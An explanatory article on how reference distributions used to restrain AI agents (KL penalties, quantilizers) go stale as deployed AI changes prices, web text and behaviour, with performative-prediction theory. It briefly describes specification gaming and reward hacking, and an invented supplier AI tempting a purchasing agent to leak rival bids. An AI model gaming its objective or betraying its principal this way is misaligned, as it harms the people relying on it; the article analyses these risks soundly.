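# Stale Reference Distributions in a World Changed by AI

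## What is a reference distribution, and how does one go stale?

A reference distribution is a record of past behaviour, past states of the world or past text, or a statistical model of such a record. The designers of an AI agent use it to judge whether the agent's conduct is familiar or unusual. An agent here is any program that chooses actions to score well on an objective, such as tidying an office or buying parts for a factory. Designers can reward the agent for results while holding it close to the reference, so that it looks for good results among the sorts of things people already do. This relies on the record still describing the world in which the agent acts. Deployed AI systems change prices, working habits, institutions and the written record, so the record can become outdated. A reference is stale when it no longer describes the situations the agent meets or the effects its actions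 have there.

### Why designers lean on the past

Objectives leave things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add penalties for broken vases, shorted sockets and damaged walls, but nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives all the others a value of zero, so a tiny gain on the task can outweigh any amount of damage elsewhere.

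*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines the true value of an action as U + I, where U is the reward the designer specified and I is everything the designer cares about but left implicit. Human demonstrations stand in for I. If the demonstrators are competent, an action drawn at random from their record should do little harm, even to things nobody thought to specify. Carey's condition is that the average of I over the record is no lower than −k, for some number k. But I depends on how an action affects the things people care about, and those effects can change while the record stays the same, so a record that once met the condition can stop meeting it.

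In an invented example, a maker of refrigeration units trains an AI purchasing agent on its records from 2019 to 2022. The records show how its human buyers responded to suppliers' quotes, including whom they haggled with, when they paid and which offers they let lapse. The company wants to lower costs, but it also wants to avoid fraud, shoddy parts and quarrels with suppliers it will need next year. It has written down only some of these aims, so it trains the agent further to save money while behaving much as those buyers did. The agent now deals with suppliers that use AI agents to write their quotes.

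### Three kinds of reference

The purchasing records are a reference made up of demonstrated actions. Designers compare the agent's choice with the choices people made in similar circumstances. The record can be quite small. For one of Carey's experiments, the experimenter played a simple driving game by hand 901 times.

The reference can instead be a past state of the world, however it came about. Amodei and colleagues describe the crudest version, a penalty on the distance between the present state and some initial state. For the purchasing agent, the initial state might be the stock levels and list of active suppliers on the day it started work. The argument for such a reference is that people have already arranged the world partly to their liking, so a disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help. But an agent with this penalty would also resist changes caused by other people or by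 nature, so researchers have proposed other baselines, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

Language models have a third kind of reference, their training text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues retrained GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict text from the web. They trained it to write in a particular style or to summarise articles, and penalised it for drifting from the original model. The reference was the original model's distribution of continuations. Text covers far more situations than a purchasing log does, but it is less reliable evidence of what people do, because it mixes what they did with what they boasted of, feared or made up.

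A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training penalizes an agent for departing from the base policy, which is usually a model that imitates people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the base policy from the trusted policy, which is what the people would really do, and the proposed policy, which is what the agent does after training. The title sums up the approach, but in practice the "I" is a model's prediction of a person, because training can compare the agent only with the model.

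### Measuring the departure

The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It measures how improbable one distribution's typical samples are under another, and it is zero when the two are the same. For an agent's policy π and a reference ρ, summing over actions a:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / ρ(a)]

Suppose the human buyers, when dealing with an unfamiliar supplier, paid on delivery 99 times in 100 and in advance once, while the agent pays in advance half the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01), or about −0.34 + 1.96 = 1.61. Cohen and colleagues explain such a number using an auditor who does not know whether the agent or the base policy made a series of payments. If the agent made them, the divergence is how much evidence of that the auditor can expect to gather. Here each payment multiplies the odds that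 it was the agent by about five on (geometric) average.

The large term in that sum, 1.96, comes from paying in advance, which is rare under the reference; the term for paying on delivery is negative and lowers the total slightly. Suppose the agent takes some action 2% of the time. If the reference probability is 1%, the divergence is about 0.004. If it is one in a million, the divergence is about 0.18, roughly 45 times as much, although the difference between the two probabilities has only grown from one percentage point to two. Designers worried about rare disasters want the divergence to increase sharply in this way when an action is very rare under the reference.

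The order of the two distributions matters as well. Swapping them in the payment example gives 0.64, because the formula then weights each action by how often the buyers took it. Cohen and colleagues use a two-outcome case to show how large the difference can be. Suppose trusted buyers would never pay a stranger in advance, the model imitating them gives the act a 1% chance, and the agent copies the model exactly. The divergence of the agent from the model is zero, and that of the people from the model is about 0.01. But the divergence of the agent from the people is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what they never would. An agent's closeness to the base policy therefore doesn't establish that it is close to the people the policy imitates, even before anything in the world has changed.

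To turn the measure into a restraint, Ziegler and colleagues subtract it from the reward. For a prompt x and a response y, the agent trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where r is the score from a model of human preferences and β sets how dear a departure is. Averaged over the agent's responses, the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence. In the payment example with β at 0.1, paying in advance costs the agent 0.1 × log(0.5/0.01), about 0.39 points of reward. The penalty keeps the text coherent and on topic. It also keeps the agent within the range where r can be relied on, because people's judgments of the original model's outputs may be all that r was fitted to.

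Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this kind of penalty was universal among leading language models, but it no longer is. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as common where the reward comes from human preferences, but note that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models left it out for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. The penalty slows training and does not always improve the result.

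A quantilizer uses the reference differently. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and the announcement, MIRI's *New paper*, motivates it with a program that sets out to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the reference by expected score and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q. In Carey's notation, with D(a) for the probability of an action in the human record:

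Q(a) = D(a) / q for actions in the top fraction q, and 0 for the rest

If the company has 2,000 comparable purchases on file and sets q to 0.1, the agent sorts them by expected saving, keeps the best 200 and copies one of those at random. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. At q = 1 the agent imitates the buyers, and as q shrinks towards zero its choice approaches the highest-scoring action on file. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the record, so the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of imitating the record. The KL penalty sets no such limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for almost any departure that the reference does not rule out entirely. Both methods take the reference as given, and MIRI warns that a quantilizer depends strongly on how its designers specify that distribution.

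### Change from outside and change from deployment

A process is nonstationary when the probabilities that generate its data change over time. Much of this change is exogenous, meaning that it would happen with or without the agent. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, mentions a recommendation system that keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas, and an advertising model whose makers forget to account for the launch of the iPad.

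The same chapter describes a lender who notices that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay their loans and those in sneakers tend to default, and who starts approving loans based on footwear. Customers catch on, and soon everyone applies in Oxfords but is no more creditworthy than before. That change is endogenous, because the deployed system caused it.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, define endogenous change formally. The standard model of a decision problem assumes a fixed probability P(s′|s, a) that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, whatever policy the agent follows. Change is endogenous when deploying a policy changes these probabilities or the rewards because others respond to it, as when people adjust their habits, organisations rewrite their rules or other algorithms retrain. Behdin,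 Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, use a wider definition that includes whatever the agent's own actions do to its surroundings. When the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, the driver ends up somewhere else, which changes the next set of possible matches even if nobody has changed their behaviour. The wider definition suits references better, since both kinds of change can make a record out of date.

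Whether the change is exogenous or endogenous also depends on whose systems one counts. If suppliers adopted AI quoting because the software became cheap, the change was exogenous to the refrigeration company's agent. If they adopted it because purchasing agents were sending more requests than their staff could answer, agents like this one helped to cause it. If one counts all deployed AI together, the change is endogenous in both cases. A company can measure exogenous change before it deploys its agent, but the response to its own agent begins only when the agent starts work, so earlier records cannot contain it.

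### Four ways of going stale

Sometimes the agent meets situations that the reference never contained. For example, a supplier's AI might offer the purchasing agent a further 3% off for passing on rival bids, with the offer expiring in forty seconds. No buyer received anything like it between 2019 and 2022. The base policy will still assign a probability to every possible reply, but those probabilities won't be based on any recorded decision about such an offer. Behdin and colleagues regard this sort of novelty as unavoidable because the world is always richer than any agent can represent.

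A reference can also go stale without any new types of case, when its common cases become rare. Suppose 80% of the recorded quotes came from a salesperson who took a day or two to reply, and 1% arrived within a minute from an early automated system. Today the shares are 5% and 90%. Every type of case is on file, but in the wrong proportions, so the imitation of the buyers has the most data on slow quotes, which are now rare. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the right response to each type of quote has stayed the same. The standard correction is to weight each old case by how much more or less common its type has become. Each instant quote would then count 90 times, but with 4,000 quotes on file, that would give 40 of them 90% of the weight. The correction fails for a type of case that was never on file, because its weight would have to be infinite.

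A change in what a familiar action does is harder to notice. The human buyers habitually asked for 5% off the first quote, and salespeople often agreed, so a part quoted at $100 cost $95. The suppliers' AI agents have since learned that the request always comes, so they open at $108, concede the 5% and collect $102.60. The purchasing agent has behaved just as the buyers did and its divergence from the base policy is zero, but the company pays more than the old asking price. In Carey's terms, the record D is unchanged while the value of the actions in it has fallen. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme version in which the inputs keep the same distribution while every correct label flips, so nobody can detect the change from the inputs alone. A familiarity check would miss this kind of staleness because it measures only how usual the conduct is, so the company would have to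 look at what it paid.

The last way a reference goes stale tends to arise when someone tries to repair it. After noticing some of these problems, the company adds its records for 2025 and 2026. By then most of its buyers were approving replies that an AI assistant had drafted, often with a single click, and the log lists each decision under an employee's name. The new records describe today's quotes well, but they are poor evidence of what people would choose, which is what the company wanted a reference for. Trivedi and colleagues sketch the same loop in radiology, where doctors confirm an AI system's suggestions and the system then learns from the confirmations. A base policy fitted to the refrigeration company's new log would imitate software, possibly an earlier version of the agent it is supposed to restrain. Nobody could separate the buyers' own decisions from clicks on drafts, because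 the log has no column that records the difference.

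## How fast do records of the past stop describing the present?

Companies rarely publish their purchasing logs, so outsiders cannot measure how quickly such records go out of date. Web text is easier to study because Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives public web pages, has kept dated snapshots since 2008. Developers have trained most widely used language models on text filtered from this archive. Researchers can fit a model to one year's pages and test how well it predicts another year's, which comes close to measuring how fast a base policy goes stale.

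### Web text from 2013 to 2025

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) did this with three collections that developers filtered from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu, which runs from 2013 to 2025; Nemotron-CC, which stops in 2024; and DCLM-Baseline, which stops in 2022. Each team filtered the pages differently, so a trend that appears in all three probably doesn't come from one team's choices.

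In all three collections, the typical document grew longer and its text became easier to compress. The mix of subjects and parts of speech moved further from the 2013 mix in almost every year. The researchers also converted each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings for each year. This average drifted steadily. By the end, the drift within a single collection was about as large as the 2013 distance between DCLM and Nemotron, which different teams built.

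Some of this drift came from changes in how Common Crawl collected pages rather than changes in the web itself. The subject mix changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the million most popular domains. The number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two collections. The gradual change in other years is harder to attribute to the crawl, and the scores that the teams used to filter for quality stayed nearly constant for most of the period.

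To find out whether the drift matters to a model, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small language model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of each collection. Every model read the same amount of text, about 8.2 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). They then tested each model on every year. The measure was the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. Because some years' text is harder for any model to predict, they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

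ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here s is the training year and t is the test year. A model's loss on a year's text equals the unpredictability of the text plus the KL divergence of the text from the model. The unpredictability cancels in the excess loss, which therefore measures how much further the text of year t lies from a model of year s than from a model of its own year. The excess loss also hints at how much a stale base policy would penalize ordinary writing. If an agent wrote exactly as people write in year t, a KL penalty based on the model from year s would penalize it for the KL divergence of that year's text from the model.

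The excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training year and the year of the test text. A model of an earlier year also did worse on later text than a model of the later year did on earlier text. A likely reason is that old pages stay online and people keep writing about the past. Pages from 2022 contain plenty about 2014, whereas pages from 2014 contain nothing about the 2020 pandemic. Deployed models are always used on text later than their training data, where the loss is greater. Because that loss grows smoothly, a model's owner has no clear point at which to replace it.

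Real base policies learn from many years at once, which should soften the effect. Thomas and colleagues also tested this by comparing models trained on everything up to a cut-off with models trained on only the last five years. The models trained on recent text usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical abstracts better, but there was no clear difference for scientific preprints (papers researchers post before peer review).

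### Old test results

Designers also keep records of how well a model performed and use them to decide whether to trust it, but these records go out of date too. Thomas and colleagues gathered 12 datasets of items dated between 1999 and 2025, including patents, court decisions, biomedical papers, company reports and software vulnerabilities. They tested 13 openly available models on them, and ran six of these again in a mode that reasons at length before answering, for 19 setups in all. The models never changed, so any change in a model's score from year to year came from the material.

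They then used each model's score on one year's items to predict its score on a later year's. If a model scores 60% on items from 2018, 64% on items from 2021 and 66% on items from 2022, then predicting the 2022 score from the 2021 score gives an error of two points, and predicting it from the 2018 score gives an error of six. Across the models and datasets, the errors grew steadily as the gap widened from one year to eight. When the researchers compared scores by month, the largest errors grew fastest. The error that only one prediction in ten exceeded was about 2.5 points higher with four-year-old results than with month-old results.

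Last year's score missed this year's by 2.0 points on average, and the usual practice of averaging all past years missed by 3.1. Both errors are small enough that a designer could reasonably accept them. Scores went out of date much faster on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that its makers keep adding to. Results one month old missed the next month's score by 8.2 points on average, and results a year old missed it by 18.7. Uneven numbers of problems per month don't explain the difference, because it persisted when the researchers drew 32 problems from every month.

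Even when the average error is small, old records can lead to a bad decision. In one dataset, models sort preprints by subject from their titles. Anyone who chose among the 19 models by their average score over all past years would have picked Llama-3.1-70B in each of the 11 years tested, although a Qwen3 model was the best in ten of them. Llama had been ahead in earlier years, and there were enough of those results to keep its average the highest.

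Different kinds of record also go out of date at different rates. In the comparison between training on all past text and training on the last five years, choosing by the most recent test results gave the better option 97% of the time. With five-year-old results, the figure for general web text fell to 51%, about the same as chance, while for medical abstracts and preprints the old results remained about as good a guide as new ones. So a designer cannot assume that how long one kind of record stays useful will hold for another.

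### How much of the web is AI-written?

AI-written text may have sped up the recent part of this drift, but it cannot have started it. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector over FineWeb and Nemotron, and the estimated share of AI-written text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then climbed steeply. The changes in length, subject and meaning had begun well before that release.

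*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 5.1 million pages to estimate how much web content is AI-generated. The pages are in all languages and come from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The study counts a page as AI-generated if a language model wrote or revised its text, and it leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

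Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that AI wrote. If a detector catches a fraction c of AI text and wrongly flags a fraction e of human text, and the true share of AI pages is θ, the flagged share will be f = cθ + e(1 − θ). Rearranging gives

θ = (f − e) / (c − e)

If a detector flags 20% of pages, and c is 72% and e is 4.5%, the estimated true share of AI pages is about 23%. Visokay and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version of this model, with two detectors and separate error rates for different types of page. They estimated e by running the detectors on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web held almost no AI text, so nearly every flag was a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in those snapshots and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

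The corrected estimate is that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. A detector is fitted to past text, so it can go stale like any other reference. If human writers pick up chatbots' phrasing, for example, a detector may begin to flag more human text, and from the flags alone this looks the same as a rise in AI text. Visokay and colleagues let the detectors' error rates shift once, after 2021. Versions of the model with such a shift estimated the August 2026 share at 22.3% to 24.2%. The version without one estimated 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a pilot on part of the data, they let one error rate vary from snapshot to snapshot, and the final figure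 ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much they let it vary. They could not determine from the pilot data which version was right. The large rise since 2022 is not in doubt, but the exact level depends on an assumption about how detectors' error rates change over time.

The rise is also uneven. The researchers sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites that many well-linked sites link to. In the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest tier. The two lowest tiers, which consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, hold about 70% of pages and account for nearly 79% of the increase since December 2021. AI text appeared on 29.5% of pages on .com addresses and about 6% of those on .edu and .gov. The estimate was 32.8% for pages entirely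 in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, but the second figure is less reliable because the detector caught only 36% of the AI-written test passages in other languages.

A designer who wanted a mostly human record could therefore draw it from universities, governments and other well-connected institutions, but that record would cover fewer kinds of organization. It could miss the small suppliers that the refrigeration company in the earlier example buys from, because their websites are probably poorly connected, like those of the rabbit breeders.

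### Why the estimates run from 10% to 50%

Other estimates differ widely. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. Pew's methodology cites a similar result from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal and colleagues, 2026), which used the Internet Archive and found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites. Graphite, a firm that advises companies on search rankings, puts the share at 50% of new articles in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*.

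| Source | What it counts | Detectors | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with 500 or more characters, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after November 2022 | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English-language sites, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% |
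| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 50% |

The estimates differ mostly because each group used a different denominator. A snapshot of the web includes pages that people wrote ten or twenty years ago, which lower the overall share. In Pew Research Center's sample, if 35% of pages newer than ChatGPT and about 1% of older ones trigger the detector, an overall figure of 10% implies that roughly a quarter of all pages are newer than ChatGPT. This estimate is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these pages are not typical of the web.

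Articles are also a special case because they exclude the product listings, timetables and contact pages that make up much of a crawl. Graphite's definition is stricter than the others. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite counts an article as primarily AI-generated only when the detectors attribute most of the text to AI, so its figure would presumably be even higher if it counted light AI editing.

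The gap between Visokay and colleagues' 33% for English pages and Pew's 10% is odder, since both used Open Pangram on Common Crawl at nearly the same date. Visokay and colleagues dropped very short pages, removed menus and other boilerplate, and corrected for the AI text that the detector misses. They estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages with the boilerplate left in. The rest of the gap probably comes from the score at which a page counts as AI-written. Pew set that cut-off to match a commercial version of the detector, and flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT.

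Graphite and Visokay and colleagues also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles reached 48% two years after ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the overall share sped up over the same period. This is partly because the overall share keeps rising after the share of new pages has levelled off. Suppose a fraction r of pages is replaced each year, a fraction n of the new ones is AI-written, and the overall share is S. Then S grows by r(n − S) a year. Graphite's figures suggest that n averaged about 35% over 2023 and 2024, while S averaged about 6%. To produce the measured growth of 4.6 points a year, r would have to be about 16%. At that rate, with n at 50% and S averaging 17% since then, S should have grown by about five points a year, but Visokay and colleagues measured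 eight. Perhaps pages other than articles have been catching up, pages are being replaced faster, or the detectors have drifted.

None of the estimates comes near the 90% that Europol, the European Union's police agency, forecast in 2022 for online content by 2026, a figure that Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) recalls. For anyone maintaining a reference, though, the figures for new text matter more than the overall share. A designer who refreshes a stale record with recent pages takes in the 35% or the 50%. (What such text does to models trained on it is the subject of a later section.)

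### Changes in how people write

Detectors try to sort pages into human and machine. Another approach is to ignore authorship and ask whether writing as a whole began to change faster. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, did this for the abstracts of 638,937 preprints in artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. For each feature of the writing, such as the average length of words, they fitted its monthly average y with

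y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T + error

where t counts months from the start, I switches from 0 to 1 in November 2022, and T counts the months since then. β₁ is the trend that was already under way, β₂ is any sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend. This design suits a record that was drifting anyway, because it asks only whether the drift changed pace.

The trend in how abstracts were written shifted in all four fields after November 2022. Words grew longer and sentences less deeply nested. On a readability formula that gives its results in US school grades, abstracts in artificial intelligence became harder by an extra 0.54 grades a year over the earlier trend, and those in medicine by an extra 0.17. As a check, the researchers also tested earlier dates for the shift. Those dates often produced a change too, which confirms that the prose was already changing, but November 2022 gave the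 largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons. The researchers don't claim that language models caused the shift. Machine translation, editorial fashion and growth in some kinds of research could each have contributed.

Some features became more common and then fell back, including the word "delve", once notorious as a sign of ChatGPT. Thomas and colleagues used "delve" as one of four markers of AI text, but a filter that relied on it would have caught less and less AI text after its use peaked.

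The change extends beyond English and beyond science. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the originals. The model used "emphasize" in 5,180 of 100,000 English endings, while the journalists had used it in 16. Juzek then counted the 20 words that the model most overused in each language in published news. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, the frequency of these words rose by 15.1% on average, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in the other eight. The counts cannot show whether newsrooms were publishing AI text or journalists had picked up its vocabulary. Text by journalists who had picked up the vocabulary would be harder to remove from a reference, because it would be human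 writing that had still changed because of AI.

### From text to conduct

For an agent that acts, a record of what people do matters more than a record of what they write, and text is an imperfect guide to conduct. If the refrigeration company's buyers start polishing their emails with a chatbot, a detector will pick up the change even though they are ordering the same compressors on the same terms. Conduct can also change while the text stays nearly the same. When the suppliers' agents began to open at $108 instead of $100, the wording of their quotes didn't have to change. Common Crawl would capture neither change, because it cannot reach private correspondence, pages behind a login or most of the large social media platforms.

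A smaller experiment by Thomas and colleagues bears more closely on conduct because it used dated human judgments. The US National Vulnerability Database records software flaws, and experts assign each one a root cause. For each test year from 2022 to 2025, the researchers trained a Llama model to imitate those judgments, using either examples from all previous years or the same number from the year just before. The model trained only on the year just before agreed with the test year's experts more often, by 2.6 percentage points on average. The experiment doesn't distinguish a change in the flaws from a change in how experts classify them. A designer would need to know which it was, because old judgments about familiar flaws remain sound if only the flaws changed, but may not if the experts' classifications did.

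## How does deploying an AI system change the world it was fitted to?

The studies of web text and test scores measured how fast records go out of date, whatever the cause. Sometimes the cause is a deployed model, whose predictions change what they were meant to describe. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such effects, describes a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same quiet road. The road then jams, which makes the app's prediction false.

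The bank example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which set out the basic theory. Developers usually handle changing data by retraining the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues asked whether the retraining ever ends if each new model changes the data again.

### The distribution map

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one distribution, whichever model the developer chooses. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map D(θ), a function that gives, for each model that might be deployed, the data the world produces once it is deployed. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on an example z, its performative risk is

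PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ)

The θ appears twice because the choice of model affects both the predictions and the data. Developers rarely know the whole map. They see only the data that follow the models they have actually deployed, so they retrain on those:

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ(now))

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

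Suppose the quantity to be predicted has a mean of 1 + eθ when the model predicts θ. For the refrigeration company, θ could be the compressor price its purchasing agent predicts, in hundreds of dollars. The mean would be the average price suppliers quote once their own AI agents have inferred that prediction, and e measures how strongly the suppliers' quotes respond to it. If training minimises squared error, each retraining sets the prediction to the mean just observed. θ starts at 0, which represents the time before the company had a model.

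| Round | Prediction, e = 0.5 | Mean that follows | Prediction, e = 1.2 | Mean that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 3.64 | 5.37 |

With e at 0.5, the predictions settle at 2, where an agent that expects $200 receives quotes that average $200. With e at 1.2, a stable point still exists at −5, but each retraining takes the model further from it, and the predictions grow without limit. In practice, buyers would walk away at some point, and the response would stop following a straight line.

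The mean before deployment was 1, but predicting 1 is wrong in both cases, because the mean then becomes 1.5 in one and 2.2 in the other. Collecting more old quotes wouldn't help, because they would only estimate the old mean more precisely. The old mean describes the world without the model, in which the model will never operate, though it may still be useful for judging the model's effects.

Predictions at a stable point match what happens, but another model may still have a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time before anyone deploys a model, and the chance of heads rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable model predicts 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts about 83%, and the coin lands heads about 77% of the time.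 The optimal model is overconfident, but it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. Minimising performative risk can therefore favour models that change the world, which conflicts with the aim of a designer who wanted a reference to limit such changes.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges under three conditions.

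The data must not shift too much when the model changes. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if moving the parameters by some distance moves the data distribution by at most ε times that distance. The earth mover's distance measures this shift as the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. In the price example, raising the prediction by 1 raises the quotes by e, so ε equals e.

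The loss must also be smooth. Training uses the slope of the loss to determine which way to adjust the parameters, and smoothness means that this slope changes by at most β times as much as the parameters or the data do.

Finally, the loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ. Tilting a bowl slightly moves its single lowest point only slightly, whereas the same tilt could move the lowest point of a flat surface from one edge to the other.

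If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition in the price example is e < 1. At e = 0.5, the distance halves with each retraining, from 2 to 1 to 0.5. The theorem also limits how much accuracy a developer gives up by choosing the stable model over the optimal one. If the loss changes by at most L times as much as the data do, the two models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other.

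If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. In one counterexample, the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl-shaped curve, and the model alternates between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how weakly the world responds. In another, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable point exists. An official who bans bonfires whenever the forecast risk of fire passes a limit could create a loop like this, because the ban prevents the predicted fires.

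### Checking the conditions during rapid change

Smoothness and strong convexity are properties of the loss, so a developer can check them on paper. Large neural networks don't meet the strong convexity condition, because their loss isn't convex in the parameters. Retraining them may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Sensitivity is a property of the world, so the developer has to estimate it. The bound has to hold for every pair of models the developer might deploy, but each deployment reveals the map at only one point. In the price example, two retrainings are enough to find e because the map is a straight line. The prediction rises by 1 at the first retraining and by 0.5 at the second, and dividing the second rise by the first gives e = 0.5. But if the suppliers' costs also rise between the two retrainings, so that the mean becomes 1.3 + eθ, the second rise is 0.8 and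 the developer concludes that e is 0.8 when it is still 0.5.

If costs keep rising by 0.3 each round, retraining never reaches a stable prediction. The prediction ends up too low by 0.3/(1 − e) every time, which is 0.6 when e is 0.5 and 3 when e is 0.9. The feedback multiplies the error that outside change would cause on its own, so a model retrained on schedule can still be much further behind than you would expect from the pace of that change.

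The theorem excludes this situation because Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the world in the basic theory has no memory and reacts to each model as if it were the first. In principle, a developer could test this assumption by redeploying an old model and checking whether the old data return. The old data probably won't return if people have learned something in the meantime. Researchers have since extended the theory to worlds with memory, but a developer would also need to know how long the effects of earlier models last.

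Stability is easier to check than sensitivity. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can retrain a model once on the data it has produced and see whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform in the world that model would create. But checking stability still takes enough data from the current world, and the amount required by Perdomo and colleagues' proof grows exponentially with the number of features in each record. In a fast transition, the world may change again before the developer has collected enough data.

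A developer who can simulate how the world will respond to a system can do all the retraining before deploying it. Perdomo and colleagues tried retraining on real credit records, but they used a formula to set how applicants changed their details in response to the model. A real lender would have to discover how applicants respond.

### Many systems adapting to one another

Now suppose that ten companies buy compressors instead of one, and that each company's prediction moves the average quote by 0.12 times the size of that prediction. A company that tested its own influence while the other nine kept their predictions fixed would find a sensitivity of 0.12, far below the limit of 1. But if all ten retrain together, the mean is 1 + 1.2θ, so the sensitivity is 1.2 and their predictions diverge. No company could discover this from its own test, and competitors may have no way to run a joint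 one.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that an agent's success can speed up such responses. An agent that exploits a pattern in old data gives other people a reason to change their behaviour, and the harder it exploits the pattern, the stronger that reason becomes. They call such optimisation self-undermining. If they are right, sensitivity rises as the agent becomes more capable, so a developer can't measure it once and treat it as constant.

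Students may plan their studying around an AI tutor, and financial regulators have repeatedly changed their rules in response to algorithmic trading. Pricing algorithms that learn from one another can end up charging more than a competitive price without communicating. Laws and professional habits take months or years to adapt, whereas a company can update a model within days, so a regulator's response to one version of a system may arrive when a much later version is in use.

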